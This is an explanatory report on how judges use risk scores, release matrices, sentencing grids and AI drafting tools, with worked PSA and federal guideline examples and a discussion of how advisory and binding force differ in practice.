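# Advisory and binding use of algorithmic tools by judges, and the role of judges appointed for life

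## The tools and the judge's decision

Algorithmic tools in court are fixed procedures, on paper or in software, that turn facts about a case into a score, a range of sentences, a recommended outcome or a draft ruling for a judge. Most are simple enough to work through by hand, but some newer ones use large language models, the kind of AI that writes text. Courts usually adopt such tools because judges differ, so two people with similar records and the same charge can get very different outcomes in the same courthouse. The law generally leaves the final decision to the judge, but it is harder to say whether the judge still makes that decision after being given a score or a proposed outcome. The answer depends on what the tool produces and on its legal force. It may also depend on whether the judge holds office for life, since nobody can vote out or decline to reappoint a judge who does.

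### Four kinds of tool

A sentencing grid is a table that gives a range of punishment for each combination of offence seriousness and criminal record. Judges use it after conviction, when setting the sentence. The US federal sentencing guidelines are the best-known example.

A risk score is a statistical estimate of the chance that a person will miss court or be arrested again. Judges use it when deciding whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, often within a day or two of arrest. Some courts also consult risk scores at sentencing, and parole boards use them when deciding on early release.

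With other tools, the judge enters the offence and a few features of the case, and the software shows the spread of sentences that other judges imposed in similar cases. Judges in New South Wales have had such a database for decades. The display doesn't include a recommendation, though a judge in a hurry could easily mistake the middle of the spread for one.

AI assistants are the most loosely defined category. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judging, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) list case triage, legal research, summaries, transcription and document assembly among the uses that courts have tried or considered. Courts can use assistants at any stage of a civil or criminal case, for example to sort incoming claims, find precedents for a contract dispute or draft the judgment.

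Researchers have studied risk scores far more than the other three, and two American ones dominate the discussion. COMPAS, sold by Equivant (formerly Northpointe), estimates the risk of reoffending from a person's criminal history and an interview. Equivant does not publish the formula, and *Pretrial Assessments*, from NAPSA, the US association of pretrial services agencies, quotes researchers who complain that the company will not share the factors, weights or scaling. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, outsiders who tried to reconstruct COMPAS ended up with something close to a weighted sum. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a weighted sum with published weights. The term "AI" overstates how sophisticated either tool is. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi looked for advanced machine learning in real use for criminal risk assessment and could identify only one case, a system at Pennsylvania's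 parole board.

### One defendant, from arrest to recommendation

Arnold Ventures, an American philanthropy, built the PSA from about 750,000 cases in some 300 jurisdictions. The tool predicts failure to appear in court (FTA), new criminal arrest (NCA) and new arrest for a violent offence among people released before trial. Staff can find all nine factors it uses in existing records, without interviewing anybody.

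Police arrest Reed, an invented 30-year-old defendant, for stealing a car. He already has another charge pending. He has one earlier conviction, for a misdemeanour (a lesser offence), and served a short jail term for it. He missed a court hearing last year and another five years ago. The points below follow the scoring sheet in *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) by Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, which supports the courts that use the PSA. The table has eleven lines because the sheet splits two of the nine factors.

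| Factor | Reed | FTA points | NCA points | Violence points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age at arrest (22 or younger scores) | 30 | – | 0 | – |
| Current offence is violent | No | – | – | 0 |
| Violent offence and aged 20 or younger | No | – | – | 0 |
| Another charge pending | Yes | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Earlier misdemeanour conviction | Yes | – | 1 | – |
| Earlier felony conviction | No | – | 0 | – |
| Any earlier conviction | Yes | 1 | – | 1 |
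| Earlier violent conviction | No | – | 0 | 0 |
| Missed hearing in the past two years | One | 2 | 1 | – |
| Missed hearing longer ago | Yes | 1 | – | – |
| Earlier sentence to jail or prison | Yes | – | 2 | – |
| **Total** | | **5 of 7** | **7 of 13** | **2 of 7** |

The sheet then converts the first two totals to scales from 1 to 6. Five or six FTA points make a 5, and so do seven or eight NCA points, so Reed scores 5 on both. The violence total becomes a yes-or-no flag, which starts at four points. Reed has no flag. (Staff may not actually do this with a pencil: Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) prohibit scoring by hand, to avoid mistakes.)

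So far there is only a rather indirect prediction. A failure-to-appear (FTA) score of 5 is a rank, and the share of people with that score who miss court varies from one court system to another. *Evidence to Move Forward* (Lovins and Magnuson, 2026) found that 43.6% of people with a score of 5 missed court in Multnomah County, Oregon. *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment* (Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg, 2025) put the figure at 50% in two New Mexico districts. These are group rates, so they don't establish whether Reed will miss court.

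A court turns the scores into a recommendation using a second document, which local officials write. New Jersey's version, New Jersey Courts' *Pretrial Release Recommendation Decision Making Framework (DMF)* (2024), has twelve steps. Several check the charge against lists of serious offences, none of which includes car theft. Another identifies anyone who scores 6 on either scale, which Reed does not. His case therefore reaches the central grid, where the recommendation for FTA 5 and NCA 5 is release on the strictest terms available: a phone call and a face-to-face meeting every other week, plus electronic monitoring or home detention.

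The same two scores lead to a different recommendation in New Orleans. The City of New Orleans' *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model* puts Reed in the top risk level, for which it recommends a detention hearing, with maximum supervision if the judge releases him. The Superior Court of Calaveras County's *Sample Release Matrix, using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA)*, from California, puts him in Release Level 2, where the highest level is 3.

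### Who draws the line between release and detention

Reed's history and the arithmetic are identical in all three places, but the recommendations differ because different committees wrote the tables. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* advises judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers, police, jail staff and others to meet and choose a release level for each box of the grid, considering the law, the research and the supervision the county can afford. The guide calls the results "presumptive conditions", meaning a starting point for the judge, rather than "recommendations". Under either name, the group has chosen a proposed outcome for each pair of scores before any particular defendant appears.

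Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, which supports the PSA, says in its guide *Promoting Success* that a release matrix "should never include detention". It argues that state law sets the grounds for holding someone before trial, and that a judge should apply them after a hearing with due process and use the matrix only after deciding on release. Judges in Multnomah County follow this approach, using the scores to set the intensity of monitoring but not to choose between release and jail. New Jersey and New Orleans included detention in their matrices, a policy choice they were free to make but that the statistics did not require.

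If Reed had missed two hearings in the past two years instead of one, his FTA total would have been 7 instead of 5, his scaled score would have been 6, and New Jersey's recommendation would have changed from release to "No Release Recommended". Yet in two other places, court attendance differed little between people with scores of 5 and 6. In New Mexico, Severson and colleagues found that 50.0% of people with an FTA score of 5 came to court, against 48.5% of those with a 6. In Multnomah County, people with a 6 missed court very slightly less often than people with a 5. Closer supervision may have held down the failures in the top group, so New Jersey's own figures could look different. Still, it is hard to find a reason in these figures for putting the line between 5 and 6.

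Even with better data, someone would still have to choose a threshold. The New Mexico sample had 710 people with an FTA score of 6. A rule that jailed all of them would have stopped about 366 people from missing court and locked up about 344 who did come. Extending the rule to everyone with a 5 would have added 1,004 people, half of whom came to court. Whether either rule is justified depends on how bad a missed hearing is compared with weeks or months in jail, which no formula for predicting missed hearings can determine. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi make the general point that choosing a threshold is a normative matter, not an empirical one, because lowering it reduces misses but produces more false alarms.

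New Jersey has also changed its table for reasons unrelated to prediction. The entry for the highest-risk defendants originally listed two options, detention or release on stringent conditions. According to the New Jersey Superior Court Appellate Division (2017), court administrators had meant detention to be the preferred option, and in March 2017 they reworded the entry to "No Release Recommended". The trial judge in that case had ruled without this clarification and denied the prosecution's motion. In October 2024 the state legislature created two new burglary offences. The Supreme Court of New Jersey (2024) adjusted its rules the following month, and the revised table lists both offences among those that, together with a firearms charge, lead to "No Release Recommended" whatever the defendant's scores.

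### What reaches the judge and what reaches the formula

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi use a notation that separates a tool's recommendation from the judge's decision. *Y* is the outcome, for instance whether the defendant misses court. The tool's prediction is *f*(*X*), where *X* stands for recorded facts such as age and past convictions. The judge's own prediction is *g*(*X*, *U*, *ε*), where *U* is relevant information that is not in the records and *ε* is noise, meaning things that affect the judge but are of little or no use in predicting *Y*. The decision *D* is a further step, because a judge may also weigh matters that are not predictions, such as deterrence or retribution at sentencing.

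*U* can matter a great deal. Suppose Reed missed last year's hearing because he was in hospital. The PSA counts a missed hearing if the court responded with a warrant or something similar, whatever the reason for the absence, but a judge can ask why he missed it. Without that missed hearing, Reed would have 3 FTA points and 6 NCA points, which makes him a 4 on both scales. New Jersey's grid would then recommend ordinary monitoring, with a monthly call and a monthly meeting but no home detention. The guide to the matrix lists other things a judge should consider: the severity of the charge, what the lawyers and any victims say, and whether the defendant has a job and somewhere to live.

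The most striking gap is how little the current charge affects the scores. A 30-year-old with no record who is arrested for murder scores 1 on both scales, the lowest possible. He does not get the violence flag either, because a violent current offence adds two points and the flag requires four. The guide acknowledges the problem and suggests adding instructions for serious charges to local tables, as New Jersey does with its lists of offences.

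Judges' decisions also contain noise, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give fatigue and the defendant's demeanour as examples. Neither affects a sum of points, so the same record produces the same score whatever the time of day. The records themselves can mislead, because arrest data carry any bias in the policing that produced them. But a judge sitting in court cannot easily tell useful information (*U*) from noise (*ε*). Dyevre and Shahvaroughi count an expression of remorse as useful information and demeanour as noise, but a judge largely reads remorse from demeanour. A judge who departs from the score because of how a defendant came across may have noticed something real, or may just be tired.

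### How accurate the scores are

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that a systematic review of six pretrial tools, including the PSA and COMPAS, found AUC values from 0.64 to 0.73. AUC ("area under the curve") is the probability that a randomly chosen person who went on to fail, for example by missing court, had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. At 0.65, a tool puts about one in three of these pairs in the wrong order, so its scores provide some information, but not much. Lovins and Magnuson write that such tools predict better than professional judgement alone, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, who looked at comparisons between tools and people, call the results mixed.

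The recent local studies of the PSA found AUCs in or near the same range. In New Mexico, the AUC was 0.713 for missed court dates and 0.678 for new arrests. In Multnomah County, it was 0.633 for missed court dates and 0.658 for new arrests. Among people there facing felony charges, as Reed would be, the figures were lower, at 0.587 and 0.592, which Lovins and Magnuson class as weak evidence of prediction.

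The violence flag performs worst, with an AUC of 0.584 in New Mexico and 0.524 in Multnomah County. In Multnomah County, about 10% of flagged people were arrested for a new violent offence, against about 6% of the rest. The county had already decided to leave the flag out of its reports to judges, for fear of misinforming them. In New Jersey, a flag together with a current violent charge produces a preliminary recommendation of "No Release Recommended".

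## Degrees of force, from information to binding rule

The damage an arbitrary cut-off or a weak violence flag can do depends on what the judge must do with the resulting recommendation. A recommendation's formal force is what follows in law if the judge decides otherwise. Its practical force is how far it moves decisions from what they would have been without it. People often confuse the two, partly because "advisory" can describe a tool that judges are free to ignore or one that they do ignore.

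### A scale of formal force

| What the judge must do | Class | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, but may look | Advisory | COMPAS at sentencing in Wisconsin |
| Look | Advisory | Alabama's sentencing worksheets from 2006 |
| Look, and explain an override | Advisory | Delaware's sentencing guidelines, as of 2008 |
| Follow, unless a reason of an accepted kind applies | Presumptive | Alabama's worksheets for nonviolent offences from 2013 |
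| Follow | Binding | The federal "three strikes" law |

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let sentencing judges consult COMPAS but forbade them to rely on it alone when deciding whether to imprison someone (Donohue, 2019, *A Replacement for Justitia's Scales?*). The court also required that judges receive a warning about the tool's limitations. A Wisconsin judge therefore takes a legal risk by relying too heavily on the score, but not by ignoring it.

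Alabama has used two of the steps, which makes it unusually informative. As Edwards, Rushin and Colquitt (2019), in *The Effects of Voluntary and Presumptive Sentencing Guidelines*, explain, from October 2006 judges had to state on the record that they had considered a scored worksheet, which gave an upper and a lower limit for the sentence. They could then go outside those limits, and generally nobody could appeal on that ground. In October 2013 the legislature made the limits presumptive for nonviolent drug and property offences, so that a judge needed an aggravating or mitigating circumstance to depart from them. Violent offences stayed under the voluntary system. A judge could sentence a forger under one regime and a robber under the other on the same morning. (The US federal guidelines had moved in the opposite direction, from binding to advisory, in 2005.)

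Delaware's guidelines are harder to classify, but on balance "advisory" seems a better label than "presumptive". *State Sentencing Guidelines* (Kauder and Ostrom, 2008) recorded that they were officially "voluntary and non-binding". As in a presumptive system, judges were supposed to find "substantial and compelling reasons" before departing from them and had to put those reasons on record. But a defendant could not appeal a departure, so a judge who gave a poor reason faced little legal consequence.

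According to the encyclopedia article *Sentencing and Sentencing Guidelines*, the three-strikes law requires life imprisonment when a federal court convicts someone of a serious violent felony and that person has the necessary earlier convictions. The law is a fixed procedure that turns facts about a case into a sentence, though few people would call it an algorithm.

Kauder and Ostrom also measured formal force. They asked six questions about each of 21 guideline systems, such as whether a judge needed compelling reasons to depart and whether a defendant could appeal, and scored each answer from zero to two. Based on 2007 data, Ohio and Wisconsin each scored 1 out of 12, Alabama 3, Delaware and Virginia 6, Minnesota 11 and North Carolina 12. The total is only a rough guide, because a state could score four points by requiring a worksheet and publishing compliance figures, neither of which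 restricts the sentence a judge can impose. Publishing the figures may well change what judges do, but that effect would be practical rather than formal force.

### A measure of practical force

In an invented case, a judge would have imposed 40 months without a recommendation. The tool recommends 64 months, and the judge imposes 58.

weight = (sentence imposed − judge's own view) / (recommendation − judge's own view)

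weight = (58 − 40) / (64 − 40) = 18 / 24 = 0.75

The judge moved three-quarters of the way to the recommendation, which is a weight of 0.75. A weight of 0 means the judge ignored the recommendation, 1 means the judge adopted it, and a negative weight means the judge moved away from it. If the judge's own view already equals the recommendation, the weight is undefined because there was no distance to cover.

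Psychologists call this quantity the "weight of advice". *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. On average, people moved 48% of the way towards an adviser whose description suggested good advice, 37% towards one with a neutral description, and 32% even when the description suggested poor advice. The "judges" in this literature are the people receiving advice, often on questions like the distance between two cities, so the averages are not a benchmark for a courtroom.

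The same weight can represent different changes in sentence length. If the judge's own view had been 60 months and the sentence 63, the weight would again be 0.75, but the defendant would serve three extra months instead of 18, so it makes sense to report the months as well. A high weight also doesn't show that the judge made a mistake, since the judge may have learned from the recommendation that 40 months was far out of line with other sentences for the same conduct.

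The bigger difficulty is that courts don't normally record what the judge thought before seeing the recommendation. In an experiment, the researcher can ask participants for a number before showing them the advice. But a judge who gets the recommendation with the rest of the file may never form a separate view. In that case, the baseline has to come from comparable cases decided without the tool.

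### Why agreement is not influence

A match between a judge's decision and the tool's recommendation does not show that the tool influenced the judge, though matches are much easier to count than influence. A judge who was already going to release the defendant adds to the count when the tool also recommends release. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) makes this criticism of studies that treat acceptance of advice as reliance on it. For yes-or-no decisions, the paper points to the "switch fraction", which is how often people change their first answer to the tool's.

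Suppose that judges match the tool in 70% of cases after seeing it, and that they would have matched it in 62% without it. (These figures are invented too.) Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, offer a simple model for this situation. Each judge has a default decision. When the recommendation coincides with it, nothing changes. When the two differ, the judge follows the tool with some probability *r*, which Raji and Liu call responsiveness. The match rate is then

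0.62 + 0.38 × *r* = 0.70, so *r* = 0.08 / 0.38 ≈ 0.21.

Under this model, the tool changed 8 outcomes in 100, or about a fifth of those it could have changed. Using the 70% figure to measure the tool's influence would overstate that influence almost ninefold.

The calculation assumes that no judge reacts against the tool. If 15 decisions in 100 had moved towards the recommendation and 7 away from it, the match rate would still have risen by 8 points, although 22 decisions had changed. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses a similar comparison with people who never saw the advice, and counts movement away from it as zero acceptance. That is reasonable for measuring acceptance, but it would miss some of a tool's effect on defendants.

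Finding a clean comparison group is also difficult. Raji and Liu discuss an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which one judge saw the PSA only in even-numbered cases. To treat everyone alike, the judge might have ignored the scores or applied lessons from them to the odd-numbered cases. Either would shrink the measured difference, and the tool might have more effect if the judge saw it every time.

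Match rates can also understate a tool's influence. The judge who went from 40 months to 58 did not impose the recommended 64, so a court that counted exact matches would record an override, even though the judge gave the recommendation a weight of 0.75.

### Hard cases

A mandatory minimum is the shortest sentence a judge may legally impose. FindLaw's *Selected State Sentencing Laws* gives the example of kidnapping a minor, which carries at least 20 years under federal law. The minimum has the same formal force for every judge, but it changes the sentence only when the judge would otherwise have chosen a shorter one. A judge who would have chosen 12 years must add eight, while a judge who would have imposed 25 years can still do so.

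Mandatory minimums bind judges, but they also give power to prosecutors, who decide whether to bring a charge that carries one. Edwards and colleagues cite work by Sonja Starr and Marit Rehavi, who traced much of the gap between black and white defendants' federal sentences to prosecutors' charging decisions, particularly the choice of charges with mandatory minimums.

PATTERN, the risk tool for US federal prisons, affects prisoners only after the judge has sentenced them. The First Step Act of 2018 required such a tool. *Federal Prisons*, a January 2026 audit by the Government Accountability Office, describes how it works. PATTERN combines 15 factors, 11 of which can change during a sentence, and rates each prisoner as minimum, low, medium or high risk. Eligible prisoners earn 10 days of credit for every 30 days, or 15 once they have stayed at minimum or low risk over consecutive assessments.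 The first 365 days of credit bring forward supervised release, the period of supervision in the community after prison. Any further credit goes towards an earlier move to a halfway house or home confinement.

Prisoners whom PATTERN rates as medium or high risk also earn credits, but they need the warden's approval to use them. Two people given the same sentence by the same judge can leave prison up to a year apart because of their risk levels, not counting any time in a halfway house. PATTERN has no formal force over the judge and does not change the sentence, but it can affect how long a prisoner stays in prison. For prison staff it is presumptive, since the warden can approve exceptions.

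A default that takes effect unless the judge acts is hard to classify for a different reason. Court software might issue a standard order at the end of each day, which the judge can change beforehand for any reason. It counts as advisory because changing the order requires no special legal test. Yet if the judge opens only 30 of the day's 100 files, the software has decided the other 70, and in those cases the judge has no view of their own to compare with the result. PATTERN gives some idea of how rarely a default may be overridden. GAO found that between February 2023 and February 2025, the Bureau of Prisons received 304 petitions from medium- and high-risk prisoners who wanted to use their credits, and approved 36. At the end of 2024 it held about 25,000 people at those risk levels who were eligible to earn credits. Some may not have petitioned because they expected a refusal. A scale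 of formal force should record what happens when the judge does nothing, as well as when the judge disagrees.

Software can also choose which cases a judge sees, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call case triage. Suppose it ranks 100 requests for review and the judge has time for the top 20. The judge decides those 20 freely and without a recommendation, so there is no weight to calculate. For the other 80 people, the earlier decision stands because of the ranking. To measure the ranking's effect, a researcher would have to compare the outcomes for all 100 with what would have happened under another order, such as first come, first served.

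The last case comes from private arbitration, where the parties to a dispute appoint somebody other than a court to settle it. The American Arbitration Association and its international division (AAA-ICDR) offer an "AI arbitrator" for two-party construction disputes decided on documents alone. Gowling WLG, a law firm, notes that it is available for arbitrations begun after 3 November 2025 and that both sides must opt in. According to Mayer Brown (2025), another law firm, AAA-ICDR trained the system on more than 1,500 construction awards, and the parties can comment on its summaries of their arguments. AAA-ICDR (2025) says the AI then analyses the evidence, applies the law and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator revises where necessary and issues. KJK's *AAA-ICDR Introduces AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the programme still covered only a narrow set of cases at the end of May 2026.

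The AI tool is advisory because its draft does not bind the arbitrator, even though the award binds the parties. The parties are bound because they agreed to arbitrate, while a criminal defendant has less choice about a risk score.

The draft's practical force is harder to establish. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring how much a user changes an AI's text, but an arbitrator could reverse an award by altering one sentence and one figure. An unchanged draft is also ambiguous, because the arbitrator may have deferred to it or reached the same conclusion independently. A fair test would have some arbitrators decide the same disputes without a draft.

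### When formal and practical force diverge

An advisory tool can have strong practical force, and a presumptive one can have very little. The best evidence that advisory tools can have strong force is from Alabama, where Edwards and colleagues studied 221,934 sentences by 355 judges between 2002 and 2015. They compared changes in sentences for offences with and without worksheets. The voluntary worksheets coincided with a fall of about seven months in the average sentence, although judges could disregard them. When the worksheets became presumptive for nonviolent offences, the average fell by almost two years.

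The results should be treated with caution because some of the estimates for the voluntary period were not statistically significant, and Colquitt chaired the commission that wrote the guidelines. Prosecutors might also have changed their charges in response to the new rules, although the researchers found no unusual shift in the seriousness of indictments around either date. An earlier comparison between states by John Pfaff had similar results. Edwards and colleagues report that he found voluntary guidelines reduced the variation in sentences for violent crimes by as much as 35%, compared with about 57% for presumptive or mandatory ones. For property crimes the figures were 21% and 54%.

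Other advisory tools have had less effect. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) summarises research finding that judges in Virginia used the scores less over time.

A presumptive tool has little effect when judges would have stayed within its limits anyway. In Alabama, the presumptive worksheets most clearly affected the judges who had previously been harshest, as one would expect if many of the others had less to change. Even a firm legal duty can fail for practical reasons. The Bureau of Prisons is supposed to apply credits beyond the first 365 days towards halfway houses or home confinement. GAO examined 29,934 people who could have moved there between the end of March and the end of December 2024, and found that about 71% had not received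 all the credit they had earned. Officials and staff cited heavy workloads, late planning, unresolved claims on prisoners by other authorities and a shortage of beds.

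## How the US federal sentencing guidelines work as advice

The US federal sentencing guidelines bound judges from November 1987 until January 2005 and have been advisory since then. Judges still use the grid and do much the same calculation as in 1990, but the result no longer binds them. The U.S. Sentencing Commission, which Congress created in 1984, writes the guidelines. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Sentencing Process* (2026), federal judges sentenced 61,678 people under the guidelines in fiscal year 2024.

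### A bank robbery on the grid

The guidelines are a paper algorithm with two inputs. The offence level, from 1 to 43, measures how serious the crime was, and the criminal history category, from I to VI, measures the defendant's record. A table gives a sentencing range in months for each of the 258 combinations.

Marsh, an invented defendant, walks into a bank, shows the teller a pistol and leaves with $8,000. He later pleads guilty. He has one earlier sentence of six months in jail.

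| Rule | Levels | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Robbery, starting level | 20 | 20 |
| The money belonged to a bank | +2 | 22 |
| Marsh brandished a gun | +5 | 27 |
| Marsh accepted responsibility | −3 | 24 |

The first three figures come from the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Primer on Robbery Offenses* (2026). The reduction is two levels for accepting responsibility, plus a third, at the prosecution's request, for pleading guilty early enough to spare it from preparing for trial. Marsh's jail term adds two criminal history points, which puts him in category II. In the sentencing table, the range for level 24 and category II is 57–71 months. The Commission's *Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines* (2026), effective 1 November 2026, reprint the whole table unchanged.

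The maximum sentence for bank robbery is 20 years, and the guidelines narrow the choice to a span of 14 months. That is about as wide as the law allows, because the top of a range can exceed the bottom by no more than 25% or six months, whichever is greater, except for the longest sentences.

Small changes to the facts move the range.

| Change to Marsh's case | Level | Range in months |
|---|---|---|
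| None | 24 | 57–71 |
| He has no earlier record (category I) | 24 | 51–63 |
| He uses the gun to make a specific threat | 25 | 63–78 |
| He fires the gun | 26 | 70–87 |
| He goes to trial and loses the reduction | 27 | 78–97 |
| Prosecutors add a separate gun charge | 19 | 33–41, plus 84 |

The calculation requires more judgement than the pretrial scores do, because somebody has to decide whether Marsh displayed the pistol or used it to make a specific threat. A probation officer normally makes the first calculation in a presentence report, the lawyers object to parts of it, and the judge settles the disputes.

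The last row of the table depends on the prosecutor. A separate federal law punishes anyone who uses a gun in a violent crime. If the defendant brandished it, the minimum is seven years, which must follow any sentence for the robbery itself. To avoid counting the gun twice, the judge then leaves out the five levels, which brings the robbery down to level 19. Marsh would face 117 to 125 months in total for exactly the same conduct, and the judge could vary from the robbery range but not from the 84 months. (Federal appeals courts disagree on whether every bank robbery conviction can support this charge. The one in Washington, D.C., has ruled that it cannot.)

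### Why the range stopped binding judges

Until 2005, judges had to sentence within the guideline range unless a case had an aggravating or mitigating feature that the Commission had not adequately considered. Judges also decided most of the facts that determined the range, and they needed only to find that a fact was more likely true than not.

Suppose a jury in those years had convicted Marsh of bank robbery without deciding whether he had a gun. The verdict alone supported level 22 and a range of 46–57 months. If the judge found that Marsh had brandished a gun, the level rose to 27 and the range to 78–97 months. Compared with the longest sentence the verdict alone allowed, the finding required a sentence at least 21 months longer and allowed one up to 40 months longer.

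In *United States v. Booker* (2005), the Supreme Court held that this system violated the Sixth Amendment right to a jury trial. A jury had found Freddie Booker guilty of possessing at least 50 grams of crack cocaine, after hearing evidence of 92.5 grams. With his record, that amount gave a range of 210–262 months. The judge found that Booker had possessed another 566 grams and had obstructed justice, which raised the range to 360 months to life, and sentenced him to 360 months. The Court had already ruled that any fact that raises the maximum sentence, other than an earlier conviction, must be admitted by the defendant or proved to a jury beyond reasonable doubt. Five justices reasoned that the top of the range was a legal maximum because the guidelines were binding.

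The Court could have fixed this by keeping the range binding and making juries find the facts, as Justice Stevens and others wanted. Instead, a different group of five justices let judges keep finding the facts and made the range advisory. Only Justice Ginsburg was in both majorities. Stevens himself had written that guidelines that merely recommended a sentence would raise no Sixth Amendment problem, because a judge may use discretion within the statute's limits.

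Justice Breyer, writing for the majority on the remedy, asked which system Congress would have preferred if it had known the original was unconstitutional. Congress had wanted sentences to reflect what the defendant actually did, and much of that emerges only in the presentence report, after the trial. If juries had to find every relevant fact, prosecutors would have to include each one in the charges and prove it at trial, which would be complicated in a fraud case with hundreds of victims. Prosecutors would also gain power, since they could fix the range by choosing which facts to charge or bargain away. The Court therefore struck out the provision that made the guidelines mandatory, along with a provision on appeals that depended on it. It kept the Commission, the grid and the judge's duty to consider the range.

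The remedy left the practice that had caused the problem largely unchanged. A judge can still find, on the balance of probabilities, that Marsh brandished a gun, and this still raises the range from 46–57 months to 78–97. But the range no longer binds the judge, who may impose 50 months despite the finding or 90 months without it.

Justice Scalia doubted that this was enough. In *Rita v. United States* (2007), he pointed out that appeals courts could still overturn a sentence as unreasonably long. If a sentence would survive an appeal only because the judge had found some extra fact, that fact is legally necessary to the sentence, and no jury has found it. The objection is strong in principle, though it matters only for sentences that an appeals court would otherwise reject as too long.

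### What the judge must do now

The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guidelines Manual* (2025) sets out two steps. First, the judge calculates the range, which *Gall v. United States* (2007) calls "the starting point and the initial benchmark". Second, the judge weighs the factors in the sentencing statute and chooses a sentence "sufficient, but not greater than necessary" for just punishment, deterrence, protection of the public and rehabilitation. Besides these purposes, the factors include the circumstances of the offence, the defendant's history and character, and the need to avoid unwarranted differences between the sentences of similar defendants. The judge must explain the sentence in open court and give specific written reasons for going outside the range.

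The second step lets the judge check the range and also consider relevant information that the designers deliberately left out of the formula. Congress told the Commission that education, job skills, employment record, family responsibilities and community ties were generally inappropriate reasons for recommending prison or a longer term. These limits apply to the Commission, not the judge. If Marsh has held the same job for ten years and is raising two children alone, his range is still 57–71 months, but the judge may treat those facts as reasons for a shorter sentence.

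Two Supreme Court decisions from December 2007 established how much freedom judges have at the second step. In one, the defendant, Brian Gall, had sold ecstasy as a student, left the conspiracy on his own initiative and built a law-abiding life before prosecutors charged him. The guidelines recommended 30–37 months in prison, and the judge gave him 36 months of probation. An appeals court ruled that such a large variance required extraordinary circumstances, but the Supreme Court disagreed. It also rejected any formula that would measure the variance as a percentage and require a proportionate justification, although it agreed that a large variance needs better reasons than a small one.

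In *Kimbrough v. United States*, decided the same day, the sentencing judge thought the guideline itself was disproportionate. The guidelines then treated one gram of crack cocaine like 100 grams of powder. Derrick Kimbrough's range was 228–270 months, and the judge imposed 180. The Supreme Court upheld the sentence. A judge may therefore reject a recommendation because the judge thinks it rests on bad policy, as well as because the defendant is unusual. The Court left open whether appeals courts should review such disagreements more closely when a guideline rests on the Commission's own research. The Commission had taken the crack ratio from a statute rather than from its own research.

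The federal guidelines are advisory by the definitions used here, because a judge needs no special kind of reason to depart from them. In *United States of America v. Malachi Mathias Moon Seals* (Tymkovich, 2026), for example, Moon Seals pleaded guilty to twelve counts of making threats against members of Congress and their families. His range was 33–41 months, too high for probation under the guidelines. The prosecution, the probation office and the defence all asked for probation anyway, and the judge agreed "with severe hesitation". Within days, Moon Seals threatened a former federal official. In August 2026 the appeals court held that a judge resentencing someone in his position must consider the range for breaking probation and then, when considering a variance, the range for the original crime. The judge does not have to follow either range.

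### How appeals keep the range influential

A judge may reject the range, but under *Gall* it is a legal error to miscalculate it, ignore the statutory factors, rely on clearly mistaken facts or fail to explain the sentence. Law360's *1st Circ. Orders New Look At Defendant's Role In Drug Org* reports that in October 2026 a federal appeals court ordered a new sentencing for a Boston man because the judge had wrongly found that he was not a low-level participant in a drug operation.

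*Molina-Martinez v. United States* (2016) extended this protection to errors that nobody noticed at the hearing. Saul Molina-Martinez received 77 months, based on a calculated range of 77–96. His criminal history points had been miscounted, and the correct range was 70–87. His sentence also fell within the correct range, and the appeals court saw no proof that the mistake had harmed him. The Supreme Court held that a defendant in this position usually needs no proof beyond the error itself. It reasoned that judges use the range so heavily that a wrong one is ordinarily enough to show a reasonable probability of a different sentence. The prosecution can still point to signs that the judge would have imposed the same sentence under the correct range.

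The rules also make it safer for a judge to stay within the range. In *Rita*, the Supreme Court allowed appeals courts to presume that a sentence within a correctly calculated range is reasonable. They may not presume that a sentence outside it is unreasonable, and trial judges may not apply any presumption in favour of the range. The trial judge had given Victor Rita 33 months, the bottom of his range, with a brief explanation, which the Court found sufficient. A judge who wants to avoid reversal therefore has a reason to give Marsh 57 months rather than 45, even though both sentences are lawful.

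In *Rita*, the Court reasoned in part that a sentence within the range is more likely to be right because the judge and the Commission have reached the same conclusion. This would be persuasive if they had reached it separately, but the judge has to start from the Commission's number, so the two conclusions are not independent.

The justices have disagreed about how much force this advice has. Marvin Peugh committed bank fraud in 1999 and 2000, when the guidelines gave a range of 30–37 months. By the time he was sentenced, the range was 70–87 months, and he got 70. In *Peugh v. United States* (2013), the Court held by five votes to four that using the newer, harsher range violated the constitutional ban on increasing punishment retroactively. The majority reasoned that because judges must calculate the range, start from it and justify leaving it, a harsher range creates a real risk of a longer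 sentence even if no judge has to follow it. Justice Thomas argued in dissent that guidelines which do not constrain judges have no legal effect on the sentence. Four years later, in *Beckles v. United States*, the Court held that defendants cannot challenge the advisory guidelines as unconstitutionally vague, because they do not fix the permitted range of sentences. The two rulings are compatible, since guidelines can raise the risk of a longer sentence without setting legal limits, but they give quite different impressions of what "advisory" means.

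Virginia's guidelines are a weaker form of advice than the federal ones. Judges there must review a scored worksheet and give written reasons for departing from it, much as federal judges must. But defendants cannot appeal on the ground that the judge failed to follow the guidelines or the procedure for using them. If somebody adds up the worksheet wrongly and the judge adopts the result, a Virginia defendant cannot use the error to get a new sentence on appeal, though a federal defendant usually can. Delaware also asks judges for reasons but gives higher courts little chance to reject them.

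### The changes of 2025 and 2026

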